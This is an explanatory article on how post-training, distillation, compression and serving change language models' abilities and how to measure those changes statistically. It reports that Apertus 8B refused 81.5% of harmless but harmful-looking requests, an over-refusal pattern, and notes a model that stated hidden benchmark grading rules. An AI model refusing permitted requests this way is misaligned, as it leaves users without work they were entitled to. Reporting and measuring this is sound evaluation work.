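# What language models lose and gain when they are distilled or post-trained for release

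## What happens between a base model and a released one

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. During pretraining, developers fit the network to an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code. Post-training, which covers all later training, turns it into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Most developers then make the model cheaper to run, put filters around it and offer it through a website or a programming interface (an API). A step that improves one ability often weakens another, so the released model is not better than the pretrained one in every way. Some steps mainly change habits that have little to do with ability.

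### Predicting the next token

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes how a model processes a prompt. The network has several dozen layers, and each layer computes an internal state, a long list of numbers, for every token in the prompt. The state at each position can draw on the states at earlier positions but not later ones. The model uses the last layer's state at the last position to compute a probability for every token that could follow. Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

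The weights are the numbers that determine how the layers compute all this, and training adjusts them. The model gives each token in the training text a probability p, based on the tokens before it, and training shifts the weights to lower the average of −log p. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, tracked this average for a small open model. After 7.1 trillion tokens it had fallen to roughly 1.7, so the model typically gave the actual next token a probability of about 18% (e^−1.7). The RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, from a course on post-training, puts the usual amount of training text at 5 to more than 50 trillion tokens.

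Pretraining doesn't reward a model for answering questions. A base model, which has been pretrained but not yet trained to act as an assistant, continues whatever text it receives. The lecture's example is the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the unfinished sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was", it correctly supplied George W. Bush, but then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, since pretraining doesn't reward stopping at the answer.

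Developers save the weights at intervals, and each saved copy is a checkpoint. Liu and colleagues published six, from the end of pretraining to the finished model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another open model, calls the whole sequence of stages, data and checkpoints the "model flow", and notes that most developers who release weights release only the final ones.

Even in the early checkpoints, a training step could improve one ability while weakening another. Liu and colleagues trained their base model further on long texts so that it could handle documents of up to 64,000 tokens instead of 4,000. It learned to use the longer documents, but its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 77.1 to 62.8. A second round of training, with a lot of mathematics and code, raised GSM8K to 81.5 but reversed part of the gain on long texts. The average on RULER, a test of finding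 and combining facts in long inputs, fell from 83.9 to 79.4. The developers considered this trade-off acceptable for a general-purpose model, but someone who wanted a model for reading contracts might have kept the earlier checkpoint.

### The usual steps to release

A conversion is any step that turns one version of a model into the next on the way to release. The first decision is the model's size, because a larger model costs more to run for every token it generates. Developers can train a small model on text in the usual way, or they can use distillation, which trains a small "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". Size alone visibly affects performance. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) gave nearly the same training to two models of different sizes, both from an open Swiss family. The finished model with 70 billion weights scored 77.2 on MMLU,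 a broad test of academic knowledge, and the one with 8 billion scored 70.6. But on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows unusual instructions, the smaller model scored higher, 35.3 to 25.7.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The developers train the model to imitate the assistant's side of example conversations, several million of them for both Apertus and Instella-MoE. The model still predicts tokens, but the text now has a fixed layout with markers for who is speaking, and a question is most likely to be followed by an answer.

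Imitation teaches a model to write like its examples, good or bad. Preference training adds comparisons between answers. People or other models pick the better of two answers, and training moves the model towards the kind they pick. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict these choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs of answers. For Instella-MoE, Liu and colleagues used 150,000 pairs, each with one answer from a fairly strong model and one from a very weak model.

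For tasks with checkable answers, such as a math problem or an instruction to write exactly three paragraphs, a program can replace the judge. The model tries each task several times, the program scores the attempts, and reinforcement learning makes the better attempts more likely. This stage can come before DPO, as in Xu and colleagues' work, or after it, as in Liu and colleagues' work.

Developers spread safety training over several of these steps. Only about 16,000 of Apertus's 3.7 million fine-tuning examples show refusals and similar behavior. Most of the model's caution came later, from preference training and, for the 8-billion model, from a last stage that trained it on a published charter of values. The scores of that model after each stage, in percent and with its optional reasoning mode off, show what such a sequence does:

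| Test | After SFT | After reinforcement learning | After DPO | After charter training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 65.8 | 66.6 | 70.7 | 70.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 80.2 | 85.8 | 89.6 | 90.0 |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 43.2 | 47.0 | 54.2 | 50.2 |
| BFCL v3 (calling tools) | 32.2 | 39.8 | 52.9 | 48.2 |
| Average of 37 tests | 47.3 | 49.3 | 54.8 | 55.0 |

The average score rises at every stage. In the last stage, it rose by only 0.2, while the model lost 4 points in mathematics and almost 5 in tool use. Researchers call this kind of loss an "alignment tax", which OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) defines as the ability a model loses on some tasks when its developers train it to be helpful and safe.

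After training, two steps remain, compression and serving. Compression makes the model smaller, most often by storing each weight less precisely. For example, 70 billion weights take up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. Serving means running the model for users. The provider decides how long an answer may be, which tools the model may call, what standing instructions it receives and which filters check the traffic.

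These decisions matter because the same weights can give very different results. One reason is test-time compute, the computation used for answering rather than training. With its reasoning mode on, Apertus 8B writes out its thinking before it answers. In the evaluation of the released models, this mode raised its score on MATH-500 from 51.2 to 71.4 but lowered its score on ChartQA, which asks for facts from charts, from 78.7 to 66.0. Another reason is the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, a memory and repeated attempts.

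### One question, three versions

In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave the example of a parent asking for an explanation of the Moon landing that a six-year-old can follow. GPT-3, a base model, might respond with theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it is predicting how a random web page containing the request would continue. InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3 by fine-tuning and RLHF, began its answer with "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

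GPT-3 could probably have written such a sentence if the prompt had opened like a page from a children's book. OpenAI wrote at the time that users could get GPT-3 to do many tasks with carefully built prompts. Post-training removed the need for such prompts. It also made the model less likely to continue text the way a random web page would, which is a loss only for people who want that kind of text.

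A provider that serves the chat model through an API can affect its answers without changing its weights. A filter may check a question before passing it to the model. The provider's standing instructions may ask for short answers, and a length limit may cut off a long one. The model needs a search tool to look up facts, and the provider decides whether it gets one. When Apertus 1.5 came out, providers let users choose either tool use or the reasoning mode, but not both together, although the developers had trained the model for both. A user of the API could therefore think less of the model than someone who ran it without those limits.

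Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through better prompts, a better scaffold or a little extra training. OpenAI described post-training this way in 2022, saying that it "unlocks" abilities the base model already had. Its reason was that InstructGPT's post-training used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining, which was too little to teach the model much that was new.

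The small-budget argument cannot establish whether a current model's gain in post-training is new ability or old ability made easier to reach. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) notes that post-training can now use as much data as early pretraining runs did. Developers also increasingly look to post-training to improve what models can do, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on that year's International AI Safety Report.

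### What a lower score can mean

Losses are open to the same doubt. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly before conversion and 70 after it. It may have refused ten questions it could have answered, written ten correct answers as sentences when the grading program accepted only a single letter, or picked ten wrong letters. Rewording the questions could recover the refused answers, and a more tolerant grader would accept the sentences, so only the wrong letters point to a loss of ability.

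Thede and colleagues' test suite separates three things: what a model can do under ideal prompting, including knowledge and reasoning; what it does by default, including its willingness to answer, length and hedging; and how reliably it carries out instructions, including output formats, tool use and keeping track of a conversation. In one of their cases, a Qwen model with 80 billion weights changed little on a standard knowledge test (up 0.4%) and a standard instruction test (up 0.7%) after training on legal texts, but its performance across languages dropped by 16.4%.

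In practice, refusals and format errors can account for far more than ten points. On a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, Xu and colleagues found that Apertus 8B's refusal rate rose from 3.6% after fine-tuning to 81.5% at the end of training. Some of those requests deserve a refusal, so the increase is more informative than the final figure. The model's knowledge score rose over the same stages, but a test full of such requests would make the finished model look much less able than its earlier checkpoint.

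The format error involves EuroVLM, a competing image-reading model in the same report. It scored 15.8% on questions about diagrams because it answered in prose about three times out of four, and the grader required the letter of an option. When Xu and colleagues regraded the same answers with a program that could interpret prose, the score rose to 64.3%.

Xu and colleagues also deliberately separated what a model can do from what it does by default. Anyone who downloads an open model can train away its refusals, so the team ran its checks for dangerous uses on copies with the refusal behavior removed. This gives a closer estimate of what the model can do.

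These categories are not always easy to separate. Apertus 8B's score on RULER with 128,000-token inputs fell from 61.5 to 18.9 after its first fine-tuning, and a further round of fine-tuning on long texts raised it to 59.5. Thede and colleagues classify handling long inputs as execution. But a lawyer whose model can no longer find a clause in a long contract could reasonably call that a lost ability, since rewording the prompt is unlikely to restore it.

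A model that gives a wrong answer may still have the right information in its internal states. Laubrock looked for such information in six base models and their post-trained versions using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a fact off a model's internal states. The probes did well at detecting whether a person or an AI had written a German text, but the models didn't use this information in their own answers, and post-training made those answers worse on average. The probes were also perfect or nearly perfect in every model at detecting whether a statement containing a negation was true. Several base models still answered this question badly, and post-training corrected this. In both cases, post-training mostly changed how the models used the information in their answers. Whether that counts as a change in ability depends on how much help a model is allowed before it is tested,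 so results on elicitation are important for measuring loss.

Anyone can download the Apertus or Instella-MoE checkpoints and test each stage. But the most capable models are available only through their developers' own interfaces, and a published score may belong to an internal version, a model or configuration that only the developer can use. This raises the questions of what the conversions changed in the model and what an outsider can infer about one version from another version's score.

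## How to compare a model before and after conversion

A comparison starts with two frozen versions of a model, such as a base checkpoint and the assistant made from it. The tester gives both the same questions, allows each the same number of attempts and records every result. If nothing else changed, any difference should come from the conversion. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, lists settings that change a score while the weights stay the same. These include the maximum answer length, whether reasoning mode is on, how strictly the grading program parses answers, and how much randomness goes into picking tokens. The guide says to run the trained model and the baseline through the identical evaluation, instead of taking the baseline's score from someone else's paper.

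It is harder to test both versions the same way when one is a base model. A base model has had little or no training on the chat layout, so a chat prompt partly tests how well it handles an unfamiliar kind of text. Testers usually give the base model several solved examples followed by the question, and give the assistant the same question as a chat message. They change only the layout, keeping the questions, the number of attempts and the standard for a correct answer the same. Testing both versions in both layouts, where possible, shows how much the layout matters.

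### Reading the answers the same way

Even with identical prompts, a grading program can favor one version because of how it formats its answers. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, compared the base model Qwen2.5-7B with a version that other researchers had trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning. On a question about average speed, the base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s". The trained model put the letter B in a box, using a typesetting command that marks final answers in mathematics. Both were right, but a grading program that looks only for boxes credited only the trained model. When the same outputs for 500 science questions were graded three ways, the trained model's gain was 30.6 points with this program, 9.8 with one that accepts either form, and 1.0 with one that also picks up option letters elsewhere in the text.

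Lyu repeated this for four pairs of models with about 7 billion weights, on three multiple-choice tests. When one program read both models' answers by the same rules, 82% of the gain that existing graders had reported disappeared. When language models read the answers instead, 77% disappeared. But almost none of the gain disappeared for a pair with 32 billion weights, because that base model already boxed its answers when asked. Lyu chose the prompts and matched the graders to the tests, so the 82% does not estimate how inflated published gains are. The results are a good reason to save the raw outputs, since anyone can then regrade them without running the models again.

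### How large a difference has to be

Take again the model that answered 80 of 100 questions correctly before conversion and 70 after it. With a different 100 questions of the same kind, both scores would have come out slightly differently. The standard error (SE) measures the typical size of this variation. For a score p, written as a fraction, on n independent questions that are each right or wrong, it is

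SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends printing the standard error next to every score. Here it is 4.0 points for the first score and 4.6 for the second. If the two versions had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(4.0² + 4.6²), or 6.1 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed 10-point drop, so the true change could be anything from a loss of 22 points to a gain of 2, and the test would not have established a loss.

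If both versions answered the same questions, the tester can compare them question by question. Suppose that out of 100 questions, 68 were right both times, 18 were wrong both times, 12 were right only before conversion, and 2 were right only after. The score fell from 80% to 70%. Each question has a difference of −1, 0 or +1, and the spread of these differences gives a standard error of 3.6 points. The 95% confidence interval for the change is therefore −17 to −3 points, which is stronger evidence of a loss than the two overall scores would give without the question-by-question results.

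Pairing helps because much of the variation in a score comes from how hard the questions happen to be. A hard question tends to lower both scores, so it has little effect on the difference between them. Miller gives the relation as

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

where r is the correlation between the two versions' results across the questions, about 0.65 in this example. Two versions of one model will usually agree on which questions are hard, so pairing is especially useful for studying conversions.

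Some small losses in published tables, such as Apertus 8B's 4-point drop on MATH-500 in its last stage of training, need to be checked problem by problem. With 500 problems, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so comparing only the two overall scores could not rule out chance, but comparing the results on each problem might.

A model can also answer the same question differently on different attempts. Averaging several attempts reduces this noise, but not the noise from the choice of questions. Wang (2025) calculated the effect in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two models that score around 50% must differ by 11 points before an unpaired comparison with one attempt per problem is significant at the usual 5% level. Pairing the models' results on each problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over several attempts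 lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Miller advises against removing the randomness by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how freely the software picks less likely tokens, because doing so changes the behavior being tested. In one of Miller's examples, setting the temperature to zero raises the expected score on a true-or-false test from 67% to 75%. Using more questions is safer. Miller estimates that a paired test needs about 1,000 questions to detect a 3-point difference four times out of five.

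These formulas assume that the questions are independent, but a reading test may include a dozen questions about one passage. When Miller accounted for this on a reading test called DROP, the standard error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34. Such underestimates seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. One useful check in its own method is to compare two sets of answers from the same model. The true difference is zero, so a procedure that keeps finding a difference is faulty.

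Comparing six checkpoints with each other means testing 15 pairs, and with that many tests, one difference may well look significant by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the paired method to any number of models and recommends correcting for the number of comparisons.

### Several attempts at each question

For some purposes it matters whether a model can solve a problem at all, even if it usually fails. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by collecting n attempts at a problem, where n is at least k, and counting the c correct ones:

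pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose only wrong ones. If a model gets 2 of 10 attempts right and k is 5, then 56 of the 252 possible groups of five attempts contain no correct answer. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. The tester averages this value across all problems.

A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives 67% for the same case. It treats the five attempts as if the same one could be drawn twice, and its estimates are too low on average.

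Both versions should get the same number of attempts per problem, k. Codex, the programming model that Chen and colleagues tested, solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100. Comparing one version's score at one attempt with the other's at 100 could therefore show a gain of 41 points between two identical models. Both versions should also be tested at several temperatures, because the best temperature depends on k. For a smaller version of Codex, it was 0.2 with one attempt and 0.8 with 100.

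In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that reports on reinforcement learning often give the trained model more attempts than the base model. They retested published models with the same grader and 32 attempts per problem. On AIME 2024, a contest with only 30 problems, a small model called Open-RS3 scored 30.9% instead of the reported 46.7%. But another model's score on the AMC 2023 contest rose from 79.3% to 85.7%.

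When a question has few possible answers, a model can score well at large k by guessing. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) describes a set of probability problems whose answers take only 30 different values. A base model reached 100% with 8,192 attempts at each problem, but random guessing would have done about as well. This matters when comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning, because the two pass@k curves can cross as k grows.

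### Unanswered questions and confidence

To avoid counting refusals and other missing answers as lost knowledge, the tester can report the number of unanswered questions separately and compare accuracy only on the questions both versions answered.

Tu and colleagues compared models' accuracy on the questions that both had attempted in a factual test. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave no readable answer to 2,492 questions, while a reasoning model from the same family left only 76 unanswered. On the questions both had attempted, their accuracy was almost the same, at 17.4% and 17.5%. The reasoning model would still score higher on the whole test if even a few of its extra answers were right. DeepSeek-R1, which its developer made from DeepSeek-V3 by reinforcement learning, left 81 questions unanswered, compared with 480 for V3. Accuracy on the questions both had attempted also rose, from 27.5% for V3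 to 34.6% for R1.

Whether extra answers are useful depends partly on whether the model signals its doubts. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. To measure it, the tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, such as 50–60% and 90–100%, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives the expected calibration error (ECE) as

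ECE = Σ (|Bₘ|/n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

where |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, n is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 95% confidence, of which 48 (80%) are right, and 40 answers with 55% confidence, of which 22 (55%) are right. The first bin contributes 0.6 × 0.15 and the second nothing, so the ECE is 0.09.

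*Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) points out that expected calibration error (ECE) does not show whether a model is too confident or not confident enough. Sometimes the model's accuracy does. In Tu and colleagues' test, the ECE was 0.59 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and 0.64 for the reasoning model. Both were right only about 17% of the time, too rarely to be underconfident by that much, so they were far too confident. The error fell from 0.50 for DeepSeek-V3 to 0.32 for R1. The confidence figures must also come from the same source before and after conversion, because a percentage that a model writes down may differ from one computed from its token probabilities.

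### Running base models as agents

An agent is a model that works on a task by issuing commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Agent software is normally built for an assistant that follows instructions and calls tools in a fixed format, so developers have mostly judged the agent abilities of base models indirectly, for example with multiple-choice questions based on recordings of other agents. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (October 2026), Qin, Huang and colleagues at Tencent and Shanghai Jiao Tong University describe Agent Scaffold Adaptation for Pretraining Evaluation (ASAP), a way to run base models on the full tasks without changing their weights.

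ASAP has the base model continue a log, or trajectory, of an agent's work, in which thoughts, commands and the computer's responses alternate. The model writes the next thought and command. The software then stops it, runs the command and adds the real output to the log. This repeats for up to 30 steps. If the model tries to submit its work before editing any code, or repeats an action without making progress, the software gives it one hint. A second failure of the same kind ends the attempt.

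For each task, the researchers started the log with the first three steps of a trajectory by an instruction-tuned model (Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.2 or MiniMax M2.7), and gave every base model the same opening. These steps might list the files in a project or open a relevant one. The researchers checked that the steps did not reveal the solution, and stopped at three because some longer openings contained parts of it.

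The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The agent has to change a project's code so that it passes a set of tests. On a random sample of 100 tasks, with three attempts at each, Qin and colleagues first compared four ways of writing the log. JSON is a strict data format full of brackets and quotation marks, Markdown is lightly formatted prose, and XML puts labeled tags around each part. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded:

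| Format of the log | Qwen3.5-35B base | MiMo-V2.5 base |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 4.33 | 14.67 |
| Markdown | 21.67 | 30.67 |
| XML | 27.00 | 38.00 |
| Markdown with XML | 33.00 | 42.00 |

Someone who tried only JSON would have concluded that Qwen3.5's base model could hardly do this work. The difference between 4% and 33% is far too large to be chance. With 100 tasks, the mixed format's advantage over plain XML is less certain, although both models showed it.

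The borrowed opening helped too. Without it, Qwen3.5's success rate fell from 33.00% to 24.00%, and MiMo's fell from 42.00% to 28.00%. Which model wrote the opening mattered much less. When Qin and colleagues replaced all the openings with ones from GLM-5.3-Flash, no score moved by more than 3 points.

Six base models attempted each of the 500 tasks eight times. Qwen3.5-35B succeeded in 34.23% of attempts and solved 56.20% of the tasks at least once, but it solved only 67 tasks all eight times. The older Qwen3-30B succeeded in 7.38% of attempts, solved 24.20% of the tasks at least once, and solved none all eight times. These runs used agent software called SWE-agent. Replacing it with OpenHands raised the success rate of a smaller Qwen3.5 model from 21.85% to 32.95% but lowered Qwen3-30B's from 7.38% to 4.00%.

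ASAP also detected changes during pretraining that conventional tests missed. In the last third of one training stage of the researchers' own model, the success rate rose by 4.35 points while the average on conventional tests rose by 0.09. The largest jump between stages, from 10.15% to 27.30%, came when they added trajectory-like data and longer texts together, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

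Finally, Qin and colleagues compared two base models with their post-trained versions. The figures are percentages:

| What happened | Qwen3.5 base | Qwen3.5 post-trained | MiMo-V2.5 base | MiMo-V2.5 post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the task | 34.23 | 49.40 | 37.70 | 74.00 |
| Made a valid edit to the code | 69.99 | 79.41 | 62.12 | 96.34 |
| Ran tests | 85.90 | 96.80 | 76.80 | 99.77 |
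| Edited again after a failed test | 31.80 | 63.78 | 28.28 | 57.27 |
| Explicitly submitted the work | 20.57 | 52.17 | 26.81 | 89.02 |
| Left the code unchanged | 22.63 | 13.04 | 34.67 | 1.60 |

Qwen3.5 improved most at recovering from failed tests and submitting its work, each up by about 32 points. MiMo improved most at submitting, by 62 points, and it improved more at making valid edits and avoiding empty results than at recovering from failed tests. MiMo's base model often kept exploring the project without changing anything. When it did change the code, it was right in 63.3% of cases on the 100-task sample, compared with 43.6% for Qwen3.5's base model.

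The researchers conclude that base models can already carry out several parts of the workflow and that post-trained models do so more reliably. This is plausible for Qwen3.5, whose base model solved more tasks in eight attempts than the post-trained model solved on average in one. Reliability explains less of MiMo's improvement, because its base model solved only 59.40% of the tasks even with eight attempts, compared with 74.00% for the post-trained model.

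Qin and colleagues note that both comparisons used different setups for the base and post-trained models. The base models ran under ASAP, with the borrowed opening, while the post-trained models used the original SWE-agent software. The differences in the table are therefore not a controlled estimate of the effect of post-training. The opening favors the base models, so removing it would probably widen the gap. Running the post-trained models under ASAP as well would show how much the setup contributes.

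In a smaller but better-controlled experiment, the researchers gave four base models the same light fine-tuning on 70,000 examples and then tested them with SWE-agent. Qwen3.5-35B rose from 34.23% to 37.47%, while Qwen3-30B rose from 7.38% to 19.60%. The ranking of the four models stayed the same, which suggests that ASAP had measured something that carries over to the usual setup, although four models allow only a rough check.

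### Questions the model has seen before

A high score may come from memory if the test questions were in the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) checked for this by giving four base models ordinary test questions and letting them keep writing after the answer. Some went on to recite other questions from the same test. The paper counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced it in full, together with the reference answer. By this standard, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base had memorized 96.3% of HumanEval, MiMo-V2.5-Base 73.8% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base 9.1%.

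When the researchers marked every leaked problem as wrong, MiMo's best HumanEval score fell from 98.78 to 25.76. The lower score is a lower bound, because the model might have solved some of those problems anyway. The base model's original score leaves almost no room for improvement, so HumanEval cannot show whether post-training made MiMo better at programming. The researchers did not check SWE-bench for leaked problems, so their study doesn't show whether memory contributed to MiMo's results under ASAP. Qin and colleagues checked whether agents looked up solutions online and found that they appeared to try in only 17 of 24,000 attempts.

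Contamination can also happen during post-training and look like a gain in ability. On 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated grading rules that appeared only in the benchmark's hidden tests, while the earlier Kimi K3 did so on 1. Testing with new questions is the best protection. Tu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 80% of each problem and had it continue from there. It reached the right answer for 58% of the problems in MATH-500, an older test, and for none from the 2025 AIME contest.

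### How much of a teacher's lead a student gains

After distillation, the student's score says little about the training unless the scores of the teacher and of the model that the student started from are known too. The recovery rate puts the three together:

recovery rate = (student − start) / (teacher − start)

If the starting model scores 40, the teacher 80 and the student 70, the student has gained 30 points of the 40-point gap, a recovery rate of 75%. A rate above 100% means the student scored higher than the teacher, and a negative rate means training lowered the student's score.

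The recovery rate depends on all three scores, so a mistake in any of them can distort it. Suppose the grader marked half of the starting model's correct answers wrong and gave it 20 instead of 40. The recovery rate would rise to 83%, although the student hasn't changed. The rate is also very sensitive to the student's score when the teacher is only slightly better than the starting model. If the starting model scores 50 and the teacher 54, one point more or less for the student moves the rate by 25 percentage points. This is a particular concern when several specialists teach one student, since some of them may have only a small lead over the starting model. A recovery rate is therefore easier to judge alongside the three scores and their standard errors.

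## Distilling a large model into a smaller one

Distillation gives a developer a cheaper version of a large model. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, includes "minimal performance loss" in its definition of the technique. The loss is minimal for some abilities but not for others, depending largely on what the student model copies, how large it is and which tasks the training material covers.

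### Copying the teacher's probabilities

Ordinary pretraining gives a model only the token that came next. If the training text continues "She poured the tea into the" with "cup", then "mug" and "bicycle" count as equally wrong, as does every other token. A trained teacher might give "cup" a probability of 90%, "mug" 9% and "pot" 1%. The student can learn much more about the sentence from these probabilities than from "cup" alone. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean set out the usual form of the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities, which they called "soft targets".

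A good teacher often puts nearly all its probability on one option, which leaves the student little to learn from the rest. Hinton and colleagues therefore flattened the probabilities with a temperature, τ. The teacher's last layer computes a score z for each option, and the softened probability of option i, in the notation of *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019), is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

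With τ = 1 these are the ordinary probabilities. With τ = 2, the 90%, 9% and 1% for the tea become about 70%, 22% and 7%, so the student gets a clearer signal that "mug" is a better guess than "pot". The loss that training lowers for each token usually combines two parts:

loss = (1 − λ) × (−log q(actual token)) + λ × τ² × (−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ)

The first part is the ordinary pretraining loss, where q is the student's probability. In the second part, p and q are the softened probabilities of the teacher and student. λ sets the balance between the two parts. Raising the temperature τ weakens the training signal from the soft targets by a factor of about τ², and multiplying by τ² restores it. Hinton and colleagues found it useful to keep a small weight on the true answer, because a small student can't match its teacher exactly and does better if its errors lean towards the right answer.

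Neither refinement seems to matter much in pretraining language models. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) got their best students with τ = 1, and leaving out the true token (λ = 1) worked about as well as the best mixture.

### Copying text, and correcting the student's own

Soft targets require access to the teacher's probabilities. A developer who can reach the teacher only through an API usually gets just text, but can still collect the teacher's answers to many prompts and fine-tune the student on them. The student is then trained on one token at each position instead of the teacher's probabilities for all possible tokens. But each answer can include a long chain of reasoning, which ordinary web text rarely spells out.

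The weakness of this method is that the student trains only on text the teacher wrote, but has to continue its own text when people use it. If it makes a mistake in the second line of a proof, it may have to continue from a point that none of the teacher's solutions covered.

On-policy distillation trains the student on its own answers. The student answers a prompt, and the teacher computes the probability it would have given each token, based on the text before it. Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 3%. The difference in log probability is ln(0.60/0.03), or 3.0, and training makes the student less likely to write that token. If the teacher gives the token 80%, the difference is −0.29, and training makes the token slightly more likely.

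Like on-policy distillation, reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, but it typically gives only one reward for a whole answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the efficiency of on-policy distillation to the teacher's feedback, which grows with the number of tokens. In its example, from Alibaba's Qwen3 models, on-policy distillation brought a student to 74.4% on the AIME 2024 math contest in 1,800 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920. The comparison leaves out the computing used to make the teacher, which had itself been through reinforcement learning.

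Developers often use both methods. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes fine-tuning six small models on answers from larger ones. Each student then wrote its own answers while a teacher with 32 or 235 billion weights supplied the target probabilities. In a recipe from *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026), a student with 4 billion weights first trained on 20,000 solutions from a teacher with 30 billion weights, then wrote four answers to each of 50,000 further prompts. The teacher can also be the same size as the student, as when developers combine several specialist models into one.

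### Covering every answer or committing to one

The two stages of that recipe used different measures of how far the student was from the teacher. Both are versions of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If t is the teacher's probability for an option and s the student's, then

forward KL = Σ tᵢ × ln(tᵢ/sᵢ)

reverse KL = Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ/tᵢ)

Forward and reverse KL divergence are both zero when the student matches the teacher exactly. Forward KL weights each possible output by the teacher's probability, so it penalizes a student that gives too little probability to something the teacher would often write. Reverse KL weights each output by the student's probability, so it penalizes a student that often writes what the teacher would not.

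Suppose a question has two good answers and one bad one, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. A student too small to copy this might spread its probability almost evenly, or it might pick one good answer and nearly always give that. For the spread student, the forward KL is

0.49 × ln(0.49/0.34) + 0.49 × ln(0.49/0.33) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.33) = 0.179 + 0.194 − 0.056 ≈ 0.32

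The same calculation gives the other three values:

| Student | Probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its probability | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Picks one answer | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Forward KL favors the student that covers all the answers, and reverse KL favors the student that commits to one. Someone who asks once would prefer the second student, which gives the bad answer 2% of the time instead of 33%, but someone who wants to see both good answers would need fewer samples from the first. The choice of objective can therefore move a student's pass@1 and pass@k in different directions.

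Matching soft targets amounts to minimizing forward KL, because the two losses differ only by a quantity that the student can't change. Fine-tuning on the teacher's written answers does the same on average. On-policy distillation suits reverse KL, since the student generates the tokens. But this needn't narrow the range of problems the student can solve. In preliminary experiments, Qwen's developers found that distillation from the teacher's probabilities improved pass@64 as well as pass@1.

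### What limits a student

Distillation after pretraining builds on what the small model has already learned, which is less than a larger model has learned. Qwen3's base models show this gap before any post-training. The model with 4 billion weights scored 87.8 on GSM8K, a grade-school math test, compared with 92.5 for the model with 14 billion. On INCLUDE, which tests regional knowledge in 44 languages, they scored 56.3 and 64.6. The smaller model's score was thus 95% of the larger one's in math and 87% in regional knowledge. For the model with 1.7 billion weights, the figures were 82% and 71%. These percentages depend on how hard each test is, but it makes sense that facts suffer more, because a model can apply one method to thousands of problems but has to store unrelated facts separately.

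The amount of training also limits how well a student performs, especially one made by cutting parts out of a larger model. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) examines a Llama model that had half its layers removed and was then trained on about 94 billion tokens, with the uncut model as its teacher. After further fine-tuning, it had recovered only 49.2% of the original's GSM8K score and 34.3% of its score on a programming test. This suggests that even a long distillation may not make up for removing so many layers, although the training data and later fine-tuning also differed from the original's.

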